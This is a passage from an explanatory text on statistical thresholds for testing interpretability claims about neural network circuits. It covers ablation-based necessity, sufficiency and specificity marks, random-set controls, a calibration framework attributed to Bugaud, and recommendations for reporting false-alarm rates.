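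Fixed marks stop researchers from choosing a threshold after seeing the results, and they make studies easier to compare. They also require a minimum effect, which a p-value doesn't. In the earlier example, ablating the five heads removes 20 of 90 points, a necessity of 0.22. The heads pass if ablating random sets removes 4 points (0.04) and fail if it removes 17 (0.19), and both results are sensible.

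The 5-point limit on random sets gives poor verdicts in other cases. A large circuit that removes 80% of the score fails if random sets of its size remove 6%, while a circuit that removes 11% passes if random sets remove 4.9%. Testing only one random set is also unreliable. If results vary as much as those of Xu's OLMoE controls and are roughly normal, about one control set in five would exceed the limit by chance.

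The specificity mark is the weakest. If a circuit is equally necessary for both tasks, noise will push the measured ratio above 1.0 about half the time, producing a false alarm. Whether a circuit meets the sufficiency mark can depend on the type of ablation. According to the specification, the IOI circuit recovers 87% of performance under mean ablation but less than 50% under some other methods.

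Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* combines thresholds set in advance with measured error rates. Bugaud predicted which small recurrent networks would have a particular internal property, then checked the predictions on 300 new networks. Of the networks predicted to have the property, 97.8% had it, and the predictions identified 92.0% of all the networks that had it. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their thresholds, so the test can reject hypotheses.

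Researchers can't train hundreds of large language models to check a test, but they can shuffle labels, plant effects in stored results, and try the test on small networks with known mechanisms. They can still set a minimum effect in advance, because how large an effect matters is a judgement about the task, but they should set the cut-off for beating the controls by calibrating the test with the same model, task and type of ablation. Alongside the result, they should report the measured false-alarm rate and the smallest planted effect that the test detects 80% of the time. If calibration would take too much compute, a fixed cut-off is better than none, provided that they also report the full spread of the controls.
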